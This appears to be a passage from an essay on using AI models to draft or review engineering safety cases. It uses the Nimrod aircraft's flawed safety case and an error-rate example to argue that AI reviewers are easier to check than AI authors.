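Such experiments often score a draft by its resemblance to a human-written safety case, or by experts' opinions of it. Neither score measures whether the draft covers the real dangers. For example, a model that reproduced the Nimrod's safety case exactly would get the highest score for resemblance, even though that case included fire suppression that did not exist.

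Mistakes by an AI reviewer are easier to manage than mistakes by an AI author. Suppose ten of an argument's 200 steps are wrong. A model that catches eight of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound steps will flag about 18 in total. An engineer can check those in an afternoon, though someone still has to review the rest as before. If a model instead drafts all 200 steps and writes the ten wrong ones as fluently as the others, the engineer has to check every one. If the same model then reviews its draft, it may miss the errors because of the misunderstanding that caused them.

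Models could also compare a safety case with maintenance records. Given the Nimrod's leak reports, a model might have flagged the mismatch between one leak a fortnight and an estimate of one in a million flying hours. But someone had to look inside the aircraft to find that the bay had no fire suppression, because BAE's documents were wrong.

Before relying on an AI reviewer, a company could plant known errors in real safety cases and count how many the model finds and how often it objects to sound reasoning. The 45 fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues identified would be a useful start, but their two reviewers often disagreed, so several experts should first agree on which steps are wrong.
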